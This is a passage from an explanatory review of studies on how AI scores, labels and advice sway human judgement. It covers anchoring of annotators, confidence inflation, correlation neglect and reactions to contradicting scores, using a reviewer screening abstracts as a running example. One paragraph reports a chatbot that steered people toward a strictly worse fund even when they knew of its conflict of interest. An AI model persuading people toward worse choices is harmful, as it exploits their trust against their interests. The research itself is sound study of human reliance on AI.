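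Annotators given suggestions nevertheless felt they had done better. In every New York condition with assistance, they gave higher ratings to their confidence in their answers, their understanding of the task, their understanding of the community's concerns and their ability to explain those concerns. The effects were small to medium. Three of the four ratings also rose in the Boston experiment.

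To check whether people were still paying attention, the researchers mixed in test items on which earlier annotators had almost all agreed. About 12 per cent of answers to these items were wrong, with no significant difference between people who saw suggestions and people who did not. This is some evidence that annotators were still reading. But the test items were easy by design, so the results don't show much about how carefully people thought about the ambiguous quotations, where a suggestion can most easily change the answer.

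Telling annotators that the tags came from AI does not seem to have made them much more wary. It made no notable difference to how helpful they found the tags, and the crowd's adoption rate stayed between 81 and 87 per cent.

#### Testing a model against labels it has influenced

Researchers often test a language model by comparing its labels with human ones. The test is not independent if people saw the model's answers before choosing their own labels. Suppose a model labels 20 quotations, and a crowd that hasn't seen its labels agrees on 8. A second crowd sees the labels first and agrees on 17. Agreement rises from 40 to 85 per cent, although the model's answers are the same.

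Schroeder and colleagues measured agreement between models and people with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It is high only if people confirm most of the model's labels and the model also gives most of the labels that people give. GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 against the unassisted crowd, and Llama had 0.44. Both reached 0.79 against crowds that had seen the model's own suggestions. GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76 for the label about the role of community organisations in health education and support. It stayed at 0.81 for discussion of the post-pandemic future, because GPT-4 and the unassisted crowd already largely agreed on that label.

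Cosley and colleagues raised a version of this problem in 2003. A recommender system learns from users' ratings, so ratings that the system has influenced may be less useful for advising other users. For the same reason, the people who judge a pilot sample of abstracts must not see the model's scores first.

Agreement between people also becomes less informative. All five annotators chose 8 per cent of GPT-4's labels when they worked unassisted and 38 per cent when those labels were already highlighted. If the reviewer and a colleague screen the same abstracts beside the same scores, they will probably agree more often than they would without the scores, but part of that agreement will come from the model, so the second reader is a weaker check on the first.

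Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers may be easier to influence than specialists. An earlier study suggests that experts may be influenced too. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi and colleagues (2024) asked analysts to identify the topics in a collection of texts. According to Schroeder and colleagues, analysts who saw a language model's topics produced different lists from those who did not. However, the analysts were choosing topics rather than scoring relevance, and the study does not show whether experts are influenced less than crowdworkers.

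### Preferring human advice and using AI advice

In a series of experiments at City St George's, University of London, most participants preferred a human adviser to an AI, but the AI's advice changed their decisions about as much. The Ukrainian news site Ракурс describes the series in *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей* ("Dislike of artificial intelligence does not reduce its influence on people") and names the journal as *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. More than 1,250 participants first said which kind of adviser they would like, then invested real money in the three-stage procedure with a randomly assigned human or AI adviser. This suggests that people who dislike AI may still be influenced by its scores, although the task was investing rather than judging relevance.

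*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, a 2023 poster by Musso and Andreas Kappes, is one of two earlier reports that give more detail on what appear to be the first experiments in this series. It describes one experiment with 138 people over 32 rounds and another with 578 people over 26 rounds. The average weight of advice was 0.43. If reviewers gave a displayed score the same weight, one who started at 40 and saw an 80 would move to about 57. The poster does not specify what generated the "AI" advice, so the experiments show how people respond to advice described as AI, not necessarily to a language model's output.

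The preference for human advice was also slight. On a scale from 0 (strong preference for AI) to 100 (strong preference for a human), with 50 meaning indifference, the average in the first experiment was about 57. People with strong preferences followed their preferred kind of adviser more, as Musso (2024) also reports in a short abstract on all 716 participants. This makes the news headline too strong. Mild dislike of AI predicted little about how people used its advice, but strong dislike had some effect.

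Other experiments with financial advice have found differences in both directions. In three experiments with 1,176 participants, *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) compared investment recommendations from ChatGPT with those from a financial professional. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. Yet when they could choose an adviser, most chose the professional, apparently because they had not foreseen how they would react to the recommendations. By contrast, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment with bank customers, found that people followed advice more when it came from a human working with AI than from AI alone. So the equal weights in the City St George's experiments are not a general rule, and the effect of the source probably depends on the advice and on what people know about who gave it.

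People can use a model's score even when they would prefer another adviser. A preference compares two advisers, while a weight of advice describes how somebody treats the adviser they have. The reviewer may well prefer a colleague's opinion to a model's score, but the score is the only second opinion she has at her desk. She can give it a weight of 0.4 without contradicting that preference.

Attitudes to AI and choices between hypothetical advisers are therefore poor evidence of how far a score will move someone. In Musso's second experiment, participants' stated intentions to take advice from a source predicted their behaviour better than their preferences did. A question such as "how much do you plan to rely on these scores?" may therefore be useful, but it does not replace measuring the scores' effect, because people can misjudge their own response, as the participants who chose the professional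 did.

### Three explanations for the movement

A shift towards a score can come about in at least three ways, which differ in whether it should worry anyone.

In the first, insufficient adjustment, a person starts from a number, moves away from it because it seems wrong, and stops too soon. Suppose the reviewer would find any score between 35 and 60 plausible for the abstract about middle-aged participants. If she starts at 80 and works down, she may stop at 60, the top of that range. If she starts at 20 and works up, she may stop at 35. Her answers would differ by 25 points even if both starting numbers were unrelated to the abstract.

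Reasonable use of information can also produce a move to 60. If the errors of the reader and the model are independent and neither tends to be too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the model a weight of

weight = R² / (R² + M²)

where R is the typical size of the reader's errors and M that of the model's. Equal accuracy gives the weight of 0.5 that Schultze and Chen calculated, and makes her move from 40 to 60 exactly right. If the model's typical error is twice hers, the weight falls to 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, and she should stop at 48.

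A reasonable reader also has to correct for the model's overrating before applying this weight. If she knows that the model scores about 15 points too high on average, she should treat its 80 as a 65. With equal weights, the best estimate is then 52.5. A reader who gives a sensible weight to an uncorrected score will end up too high even without anchoring.

The third explanation is that she was saving effort. Reading 3,000 abstracts for two minutes each takes 100 hours. A reader who skims the text and writes down something near the score saves many of those hours, which may be sensible if the model is good and mistakes do little harm. But her judgement can then match the score without the text having much influence on her, in which case she is no longer an independent check on the model.

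All three could affect the same person in one session. Researchers can't tell them apart from a single weight-of-advice value, but they can do better by changing one feature of the task at a time.

| What the researchers change | Insufficient adjustment | Reasonable use | Saving effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number is openly random | still moves judgements | has no effect | little reason to copy it |
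| People learn that the model is less reliable | much the same pull | less weight | less copying if errors matter |
| The score comes before or after a first judgement | more pull when it comes first | same weight | more copying when it comes first |
| Accepting the same score takes less work | no clear change | same weight | more copying |

The third row follows from where a person starts. People tend to stop adjusting too soon, so a reader who sees the score first stays too close to it and gives it too much weight, while one who has already written down 40 stays too close to her own number and gives the score too little. An average weight such as the 0.43 in Musso's experiments, where everyone decided first, therefore does not carry over to software that displays the score beside the text. Participants described the same two starting points to Bansal and colleagues when they spoke of starting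 from the AI or checking against it afterwards.

Varying a score's reliability is useful because, if people still move towards a score they believe is unreliable, the shift is hard to justify as a use of information. *Understanding the Implications of Recommender Systems* presents perceived reliability and the timing of the rating as ways to test rival explanations of anchoring. Schultze and Chen list it as a robust finding that people fail to ignore advice they know is useless, which already counts against the view that people always use advice reasonably.

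In Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which strictly dominated the other, meaning it was better by any standard. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share who chose the better one fell by almost 30 points. The chatbot had just as much influence when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

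The participants chose a fund after a conversation, with no relevance score to adjust from. An AI can therefore move people a long way even when they are not adjusting too little from a number. Someone who finds funds confusing may have good reason to defer to an adviser, even when one option is clearly better. But a known conflict of interest is normally a reason to defer less, and the participants' failure to do so is difficult to explain by reasonable use of advice alone.

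It is harder to tell whether people follow advice to save effort. *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, a student thesis from 2026, counted how often people followed advice on risky decisions from ChatGPT or from another participant, with and without time pressure. Neither the source nor the pressure had a significant effect, but the block with time pressure always came second, so practice or fatigue could have hidden a difference. Time pressure also makes people's own judgements worse, so if hurried people follow advice more, they may be saving effort or sensibly recognising that they need more help. To tell which, researchers would have to measure how accurate people are under the same pressure without advice.

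Schroeder and colleagues varied only the work needed to accept GPT-4's suggested labels between two displays, showing some annotators a list and highlighting the same labels for others. Annotators with highlighted labels took 66 seconds per quotation, against 78 with the plain list, and both groups answered the additional question about helpfulness. All five annotators also agreed on GPT-4's labels most often in the highlighted condition. Some people may have been saving effort, but the researchers tested the rise in agreement against the unassisted condition, so the difference between the two displays is only suggestive. They describe the overall shift as anchoring, which fits their data, but annotators who thought GPT-4 was well informed could have produced much the same result.

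An experiment could help show why relevance scores move people's judgements. Reviewers would judge the same abstracts with scores set at random to 50, 65 or 80, after being told either that the model is usually close to expert judgement or that it often is not. Half would also have to open the abstract before they could enter a score. A control group would see no scores, which would show how accurate people are on their own. If a score of 80 moved judgements by the same amount whatever reviewers had been told about the model, that would suggest they were not adjusting enough from the displayed score. If scores had less effect on reviewers who had to open the abstract, it would be more likely that people rely on scores to save effort. Reasonable reviewers would give less weight to the less reliable model, and the control group's accuracy would show roughly how much less they should give it.

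## How scores change people's confidence

Seeing a model's score can change how sure people are of a decision even when it doesn't change the decision. If the reviewer gives an abstract 75 and then sees that the model gave it 80, she will probably stay close to 75 and feel more confident in it. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators felt more confident when they saw GPT-4's labels, but it isn't clear that the added confidence was justified.

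### Confidence, trust and accuracy

Confidence is how sure a person is that her own decision is right. Trust is how strongly she expects the model's scores to be right. Accuracy is how often her decisions match the correct answer. A reviewer with little trust in a model can still feel more confident when its score supports her decision, and her trust can grow while her accuracy stays the same.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) measured trust in individual pieces of advice by having participants rate their confidence in each AI recommendation as they received it. Other researchers infer trust from how much weight people give to advice, which may not match what those people say about the model. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance in terms of telling correct advice from incorrect advice, so more trust isn't always better.

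A reviewer's confidence is well calibrated when it matches her accuracy. If she says she is 80 per cent sure about each of 100 decisions, about 80 of them should be right. Many studies instead measure confidence on a scale from 1 to 7, which makes calibration hard to check because a rating of 5 has no defined percentage of correct answers.

### Labelling the politics of news articles

In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) tested how a real language model's labels affect people's confidence. They asked 124 US crowdworkers to classify news articles as left, centre or right. This task differs from judging relevance, but both involve matching a text to a stated description. Each participant read short extracts from three articles on the same story, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, without knowing the outlets. For each extract,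 participants chose a label and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw GPT-4o's label and rationale, chose again and gave a new rating. Half the participants saw a one-sentence rationale and half saw three points.

Each article's reference label was the leaning that AllSides, a media bias rating site, assigns to its publisher. An article can depart from its publisher's usual leaning, so some labels may be wrong. But two trained researchers who labelled the 60 extracts independently matched the reference labels 90 and 82 per cent of the time, so most extracts probably contained enough evidence to judge their leaning.

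GPT-4o did much worse than the researchers, matching the reference label in only about half of the 372 judgements. Wang and colleagues could therefore compare what happened when it matched and when it did not:

| | GPT-4o matched the reference label | GPT-4o did not match | All judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of judgements | 184 | 188 | 372 |
| Participant matched before seeing GPT-4o's label | 125 (68%) | 48 (26%) | 173 (47%) |
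| Participant matched afterwards | 140 (76%) | 33 (18%) | 173 (47%) |
| Average rise in confidence | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

Average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75, and the rise was nearly the same whether or not GPT-4o's label matched the reference. Overall agreement with the reference labels did not change, because participants gained 15 matches where GPT-4o's label matched the reference and lost 15 where it did not.

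The equal rises in confidence are not surprising in themselves, because participants couldn't see the reference labels and could recognise a wrong label only from clues in the text. They don't seem to have found many. Based on the study's counts, participants who initially disagreed with GPT-4o switched to its label in 27 per cent of cases where it matched the reference and 31 per cent of cases where it did not.

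Participants with the longer rationale changed their answers in 20 per cent of judgements, against 8 per cent with the short one, but their confidence did not rise significantly more. The length of the rationale may not explain all of the difference in changed answers, because GPT-4o produced the two versions separately and gave different labels to 8 of the 60 articles. The size of the difference is also uncertain, because only 51 answers changed in the whole study.

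Everyone in the study saw GPT-4o's answer, which is a bigger problem for the confidence result. People may feel surer after any second reading, and no group reread the extracts without help. Wang and colleagues also didn't measure trust in the AI, so they can't tell whether the people who trusted it most gained the most confidence.

### Film questions that the model gets wrong

Participants in the news study had to choose a label every time, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let people decline to answer in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions each about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film. Some participants had access to answers from Step 3.5 Flash, a real language model.

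These were factual questions rather than relevance judgements. Following good advice is usually sensible, so the researchers wanted a case in which people could not benefit from deferring to the model, and they chose questions it nearly always got wrong.

In the first two experiments, participants without the model declined to answer 36 and 44 per cent of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6 and 3 per cent. In the last experiment, the model's answer appeared automatically, much as a score does in a screening tool. With no money at stake, the share of questions participants declined fell from 35 to 1 per cent.

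Only the third experiment, which had 812 participants, measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Half of them earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Condition | Declined to answer | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| Model available, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
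| No model, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| Model available, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

Without the model, people's average confidence was close to the percentage of answers they got right. With the model and no money at stake, their average confidence was 76, but they were right 10 per cent of the time. A rating from 0 to 100 isn't exactly a probability, but a gap of 66 points is too large for that to matter much. Fewer people declined when they had the model, but that alone doesn't explain the gap. Even if everyone who declined without the model had rated their confidence at 0, the others would have averaged only about 36.

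The fall in accuracy depends heavily on the choice of questions and model. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the rest. The experiments therefore show that people can become much more confident when the advice is bad, but not that consulting a language model generally makes people less accurate. Accuracy fell well below its level without the model, so some participants must have abandoned correct answers they would have given on their own.

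Participants may have been reasonable to answer. They stood to win or lose 10 cents, so answering would make money on average if their chance of being right was above 50 per cent. Participants with access to the model put their confidence at about 74, so by their own estimate they should have answered. But they misjudged how reliable the model was on these questions, and this lost them an average of 6.4 cents per question, compared with 1.3 cents for people without the model.

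The money made people more careful. They consulted the model on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and they got more answers right, but their confidence barely fell.

In an interview for IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*, Capraro described the behaviour as "outsourcing the judgment altogether". The experiments can't fully establish this, because participants gave no answer before they saw the model's. Someone who has no idea what colour the turtle is also has little judgement to outsource, whereas a reviewer who has read an abstract has formed some view. If she is unsure, the equivalent of answering "I don't know" would be to mark the abstract as unclear and ask a colleague. She might do this less often with a score beside the text, but Marcoccia and colleagues did not test that, or whether people decline to answer as rarely when a model is usually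 right.

### Agreement and correlation neglect

In the news study, participants chose the same label as GPT-4o in 61 per cent of cases before seeing its answer. How much more confident this agreement should have made them depends on whether GPT-4o had any evidence that they lacked.

Suppose that an abstract is as likely to be relevant as not, and that two judges, each right 70 per cent of the time, both call it relevant. If their errors are independent, both are right in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of cases and both are wrong in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

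0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 84 per cent

If the second judge relies only on the same cue as the first, such as the words "older adults" in the title, the figure stays at 70 per cent. The judges now agree every time instead of 58 per cent of the time, but their agreement adds no evidence.

Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating agreement as independent confirmation when both judges rely on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physician who doesn't realise that an AI's recommendation already takes account of a test result, so counts the result twice. The capital-cities experiment described earlier was an extreme case of overlap, because the advice was only an altered version of each student's own estimate and contained no new evidence. The students had been led to think the advice came from another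 person and had no way to know otherwise.

The same team developed the idea further in a second paper. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, define overlap as the share of the model's cues that the person already has. They work with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that an answer is right. A 70 per cent chance means odds of 7 to 3, or log-odds of 0.85. If a person and a model are equally accurate on their own, the correct way to combine their evidence is

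combined log-odds = (person's log-odds + model's log-odds) / (1 + overlap)

When a person is 70 per cent sure of an answer and the model also gives it a 70 per cent probability, she should be 84 per cent sure after seeing the score if their cues don't overlap, 76 per cent if she already has half of the model's cues, and 70 per cent if she has all of them. If she doesn't account for the overlap at all, she will be 84 per cent sure in all three cases.

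#### When double-counting changes the decision

If the reviewer's judgement matches the model's score, double-counting only makes her too confident, but it can change her decision if she has also noticed something the score doesn't reflect. Suppose a paper starts with even odds of being relevant. Its title favours relevance by 2 to 1, while a detail in the abstract about the participants' ages counts against relevance by 3 to 1. The combined odds are 2 to 3, a 40 per cent chance of relevance, so she should exclude the paper. The model gives it a high score based only on the title. If she treats that score as new evidence, she counts the title twice, gets odds of 4 to 3, or 57 per cent, and includes the paper.

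A reviewer with less trust in the model would do better here. If she gave its evidence half weight, her estimate would be 49 per cent, and she would still narrowly exclude the abstract. Too little trust can therefore partly offset correlation neglect, as Kong and colleagues show more generally.

In their model, a person who completely neglects overlap can be less accurate with the AI than without it if

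overlap > 1 − trust / 2

where trust is 1 for someone who gives the AI's evidence full weight. At that level of trust, she must already have more than half of the AI's cues. The AI must also be fairly weak. With an overlap of 90 per cent, it makes her less accurate only if its evidence is less than 80 per cent as informative as hers, on the scale that Kong and colleagues use.

This paper finds that with heavy overlap, accuracy first falls as the AI improves, because there is more evidence to double-count, and then rises once the AI contributes enough new evidence. MIT's November 2026 press text about the paper, WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, makes the broader claim that when overlap and neglect are high, performance suffers more if the AI is more capable.

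### How much people and models overlap

Kong and colleagues tested their model on data from ChatBench, an earlier experiment with real language models. Crowdworkers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, stated their confidence, saw a response from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and answered again. They were not asked to judge relevance. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

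Accuracy rose from 61 to 82 per cent with AI assistance. Kong and colleagues found that overlap was small, at about 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. It was around 0.20 in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning. The data were inconsistent with workers completely neglecting the overlap, but there was too little overlap to show how much of it they recognised.

Too little trust was a larger problem. Workers gave the AI's evidence only about 29 per cent of the weight an ideal reasoner would have. GPT-4o alone was right 88 per cent of the time, while workers using it were right 85 per cent. When workers disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it about 70 per cent of the time. A simulated rule that followed it in about 92 per cent of disagreements would have raised their accuracy to almost 88 per cent. A similar rule for Llama did worse than the real workers, who could read its answers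 and judge the reasoning.

The ideal reasoner used information that the workers didn't have. Kong and colleagues calculated the AI's evidence by running each question up to 50 times and counting how often the AI was right, but no worker could see these results. Part of what they call undertrust may therefore be reasonable caution from people who didn't know how reliable the AI was on a given question. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants also lacked this information, but they trusted the model far too much. In both experiments, people needed to know how accurate the model was on the kind of question they were answering.

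A person's errors and a model's may overlap more when both read the same short text. Before seeing any of GPT-4o's labels, participants in the news study matched the reference label in 68 per cent of cases where GPT-4o did and 26 per cent of cases where it did not. If their errors had been unrelated to GPT-4o's, the two figures would have been about the same. One participant wrote of GPT-4o's reasons, "The points that it's making about the contrast is exactly how I assessed it." A rationale that cites phrases a reader had already noticed suggests that both relied on the same evidence, so the agreement is less reassuring than it may seem.

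The study's counts also allow a rough estimate of how much agreement with GPT-4o should have raised participants' confidence. When participants initially agreed with GPT-4o, they matched the reference label 55 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent overall. If participants' errors had been unrelated to GPT-4o's, and both had been spread evenly over the two wrong labels, the figure would have been about 63 per cent. Agreement therefore justified somewhat more confidence, but only about half the increase that independent confirmation would have justified.

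### When a rise in confidence is warranted

A person can have good reason to become more confident in her answer without changing it. If she tends to be right more often when the model agrees with her, its agreement should raise her confidence and its disagreement should usually lower it. In the news study, participants' first answers matched the reference labels in 55 per cent of the cases where GPT-4o agreed with the participant and 33 per cent of those where it did not. A well-calibrated participant would have become more confident when GPT-4o agreed and less confident when it did not.

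A well-calibrated person's average confidence equals her accuracy, so seeing scores should raise her confidence only as much as it raises her accuracy. ChatBench workers gained 21 percentage points in accuracy, so they had reason to feel much more confident. Participants in the news study became no more accurate, so their average confidence should have risen only if they had been underconfident before. That seems unlikely, because they rated their confidence at 5.29 out of 7 and matched fewer than half of the reference labels, although ratings on this scale can't be compared precisely with accuracy.

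To estimate overlap, awareness of overlap and trust, Kong and colleagues need the person's judgements with and without the AI, the AI's own judgement, and the correct answer. Checking whether a rise in confidence is warranted also requires the person's confidence in each judgement, preferably as a percentage, and a control group that judges each item twice without seeing a score.

To check whether scores change her confidence by the right amount, a reviewer could collect most of the data she needs from a few hundred abstracts that an expert panel has also judged. She would record her decision and her percentage confidence in it before and after seeing each score. Suppose she was right on 75 per cent of the abstracts by herself, and on 80 per cent of those where the model agreed with her. If its agreement raised her average confidence on those abstracts to 80 per cent, the increase would be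 justified. If it raised her confidence to 90 per cent, she would be treating the model as more independent, or more accurate, than it is. She should also look separately at the abstracts where the model disagreed with her, because an average over all the abstracts could hide a loss of confidence there.

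## What people do when the score contradicts them

Suppose the reviewer has decided to exclude an abstract and then sees that the model gave it a high score. As with any advice, she can keep her decision, switch to the model's or, if she is giving a score herself, choose one in between. She can also reread the abstract first. Because rereading can lead to any of these answers, researchers have to look for signs of it in decision times or mouse clicks.

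### A benchmark for disagreement

Suppose she is 70 per cent sure that the abstract is irrelevant, and that she is right 70 per cent of the time when she feels this sure. The model is right 80 per cent of the time, on relevant and irrelevant abstracts alike, and its errors are unrelated to hers. In 100 such cases, she would be right and the model wrong in 70 × 0.2 = 14, and the model would be right and she would be wrong in 30 × 0.8 = 24. They would disagree 38 times, and the chance that the model is right in a disagreement is

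24 / (24 + 14) = 63 per cent

She should therefore switch, with 63 per cent confidence in her new answer. She ends up less sure than she was of her old answer, even though the new one is now more likely to be right.

With two possible answers and unrelated errors, she should switch whenever her confidence is lower than the model's accuracy. For a model that is right 80 per cent of the time, this gives:

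| Her confidence before | What she should do | Her confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | switch | 73% |
| 70% | switch | 63% |
| 80% | either | 50% |
| 90% | keep her answer | 69% |
| 95% | keep her answer | 83% |

Rereading is most useful where she and the model disagree. If she followed the model in all 100 cases, she would make 20 errors, 14 of them in the 38 disagreements. Rereading only those 38 abstracts would give her a chance to correct 14 of the 20 errors.

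When a person and a model tend to be wrong in the same cases, their agreement is less reassuring, but the case for following the more accurate of the two when they disagree is stronger. Suppose the person is still right in 70 of the 100 cases and the model in 80, but both are now wrong in 15 instead of 6. They disagree in only 20 cases, and the model is right in 15 of those, or 75 per cent.

When a model overrates relevance, the reviewer has to calculate separately for high and low scores. The model in the earlier example gives high scores to 90 per cent of relevant abstracts and 20 per cent of irrelevant ones. If the reviewer is 85 per cent sure that an abstract is irrelevant and it scores high, the chance that it is relevant rises from 15 to 44 per cent, so her original answer is still more likely to be right. If she is 85 per cent sure that an abstract is relevant and it scores low, the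 chance that it is irrelevant rises from 15 to 59 per cent. She might still include both, because missing a relevant paper usually harms a review more than reading an irrelevant one.

University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes research on advice in general, in which people gave too little weight to advisers better than themselves, even when they knew how good both were. They underused the best advisers most. One difficulty was applying what they knew about an adviser in general to a single decision. A reviewer can accept that a model is better than she is on average and still believe that each abstract is an exception. She will sometimes be right, but if her confidence is well calibrated, it already allows for these exceptions.

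### How sure the person is

By this benchmark, people should switch less often the surer they are of their first answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in an experiment on visual reasoning, not relevance. In each puzzle, 27 master's students chose which of eight panels completed a grid of shapes and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI's answer and could revise their own answer and confidence rating. The AI was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, in one half of the experiment and DCNet, a neural network trained on puzzles of this kind, in the other.

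The students' first answer differed from the AI's in 206 cases. Students with the lowest confidence adopted the AI's answer 81.8 per cent of the time, compared with 35.9 per cent for those with the highest. Each additional point of confidence was associated with about 42 per cent lower odds of switching (95 per cent confidence interval 25 to 55 per cent), after controlling for whether the student and the AI were right. Cohen and colleagues chose this analysis after the experiment, and the 206 cases came from only 27 people, so the exact percentages could easily differ in another sample.

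It is harder to say whether the confident students were right to hold out. On their own, students solved only 37 per cent of the puzzles, although they rated their confidence at 3.66 out of 5 on average. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time. A student who knew both success rates should nearly always have switched to the AI's answer. But the percentages Cohen and colleagues report imply that the AI was right in only 108 of the 206 cases, so holding out did less harm than the stated accuracy suggested. A student's confidence helps her decide whether to switch only if it is higher on the puzzles she has solved.

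### How sure the model is

People should give more weight to a confident model if its confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. If the reviewer is 70 per cent sure and the model is right 95 per cent of the time when it reports 95 per cent confidence, she should switch to the model's answer with 89 per cent confidence instead of 63.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* describes earlier results as mixed on how a system's stated confidence or uncertainty affects people's trust in it and reliance on it. In a 2011 study, people lost confidence in a system when it displayed high uncertainty. A 2022 study found that a model's confidence had little effect on reliance when people also knew its overall accuracy.

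Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, found that people's judgments differed more from a model's when the model was more confident. Their 373 participants read short statements about experiences such as a car accident or an operation and judged whether each was true or a lie. Beside each statement was a prediction presented as coming from an AI lie detector, though the researchers had simulated it. Both the prediction and the participant's answer were given on a slider from certain lie to certain truth. The model was 54 per cent accurate for some participants and 89 per cent accurate for the others, and participants knew the figure.

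People moved further from both models' predictions as the models' confidence rose, especially when the model predicted that a statement was a lie. The researchers had expected people to stay close to the accurate model's confident predictions. On a scale from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly true), participants' answers averaged 19 points above the model's when it predicted a lie and 5 points below when it predicted the truth.

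Some of this pattern would appear even if people gave confident and hesitant predictions the same weight. Suppose a participant would rate a statement at 55 on her own, and she gives the model's prediction the same weight as her own rating. If the model predicts 45, a hesitant accusation, she answers 50, which is 5 points from the prediction. If it predicts 5, she answers 30, which is 25 points from the prediction. The confident accusation moves her five times as far, but it also leaves her five times as far from the model's prediction. Loconte and colleagues didn't ask for a judgement before showing the prediction, so they can't tell how much weight people gave it.

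Participants' average answers suggest that accusations had a considerable effect. With the 54 per cent model, the averages work out at roughly 47 when it predicted a lie and 67 when it predicted the truth. This model was barely better than a coin toss, so the statements in the two groups were true about equally often. Most of the 20-point difference must therefore come from the predictions. People evidently took accusations into account, though they were reluctant to fully accept a confident one.

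Loconte and colleagues suggest that this reluctance may arise because people overestimate their own ability to detect lies, so a very confident model looks overconfident to them. Participants departed further from the model if they thought they were better than it, though the correlation was modest (0.34). The researchers also point out that people normally assume others are honest, and that falsely accusing someone has negative social consequences. People may therefore need stronger grounds to call a statement a lie than to call it true.

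Participants may also have doubted the stated confidence, because a model that is right 54 per cent of the time should seldom report near certainty. The researchers had in fact assigned confidence at random, so confident predictions were right no more often than less confident ones. Readers of relevance scores can have the same reason for doubt. Yu and colleagues' relevance models assigned an average probability above 95 per cent even to their wrong answers.

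Doubting the accurate model still made people's judgements worse. Loconte and colleagues measured how well judgements separated lies from true statements, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model with 89 per cent accuracy scored 0.90, while the people who used it scored 0.76.

The reluctance to accuse someone may carry over to some relevance decisions but not others. A recruiter who accepts a score of 3 out of 100 for a candidate she likes would harm that candidate's prospects. A reviewer who excludes an abstract isn't accusing anyone, so she may be less likely to resist an extreme score.

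### Written reasons: the MIT Solve experiment

Unlike a bare score, a rationale gives readers reasons they can accept or reject. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested the effect of adding rationales in a field experiment with MIT Solve, an organisation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social ventures. They randomly selected 48 of the 531 proposals submitted to MIT Solve's 2024 health equity competition and had 228 people screen them with or without help from GPT-4. The screeners were 72 experts (MIT Solve staff, reviewers or other affiliates) and 156 community screeners (students or recent graduates).

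A proposal had to meet five criteria to reach the next round:

- The application is complete, appropriate and intelligible.
- The solution has reached at least the prototype stage.
- It addresses the question set by the competition.
- It uses technology.
- It is good enough to be worth an external reviewer's time.

MIT Solve's staff considered the first and last criteria subjective and the other three objective. The third, whether a proposal fits a stated need, is close to a relevance judgement.

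GPT-4 assessed each criterion in a separate prompt, which included one proposal that had passed the previous year and one that had failed. It wrote out its reasoning and then gave a percentage chance that the proposal met the criterion. The researchers set a cut-off of 75 per cent for every criterion because the organisers wanted the model to reject more than half the proposals. It passed 20 of the 48 and failed 11 on objective criteria and 17 on subjective ones.

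Each person worked under two of three conditions: with no recommendation, with GPT-4's pass or fail decision on each criterion, or with both those decisions and its rationales. Everyone could read the full application, and a timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each proposal. Nobody recorded a decision before seeing the recommendation, so the researchers estimated its effect by comparing the conditions.

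#### Results

Screeners passed 68 per cent of proposals on their own, 62 per cent with recommendations and 57 per cent with recommendations and rationales. Overall, assisted screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. The effect depended on what GPT-4 had recommended:

| GPT-4's recommendation | Passed without AI | Passed with recommendation only | Passed with rationale too |
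|---|---|---|---|
| pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| fail on objective criteria | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| fail on subjective criteria | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

Screeners disagreed with GPT-4 most on subjective criteria. Without its help, they passed about three quarters of the proposals it would have failed. Seeing GPT-4's recommendation alone lowered that pass rate by 20.3 percentage points, and seeing a rationale as well lowered it by 31.8, so the rationale raised adherence by about 12 points. The rationale made no detectable difference on objective criteria or when GPT-4 recommended a pass.

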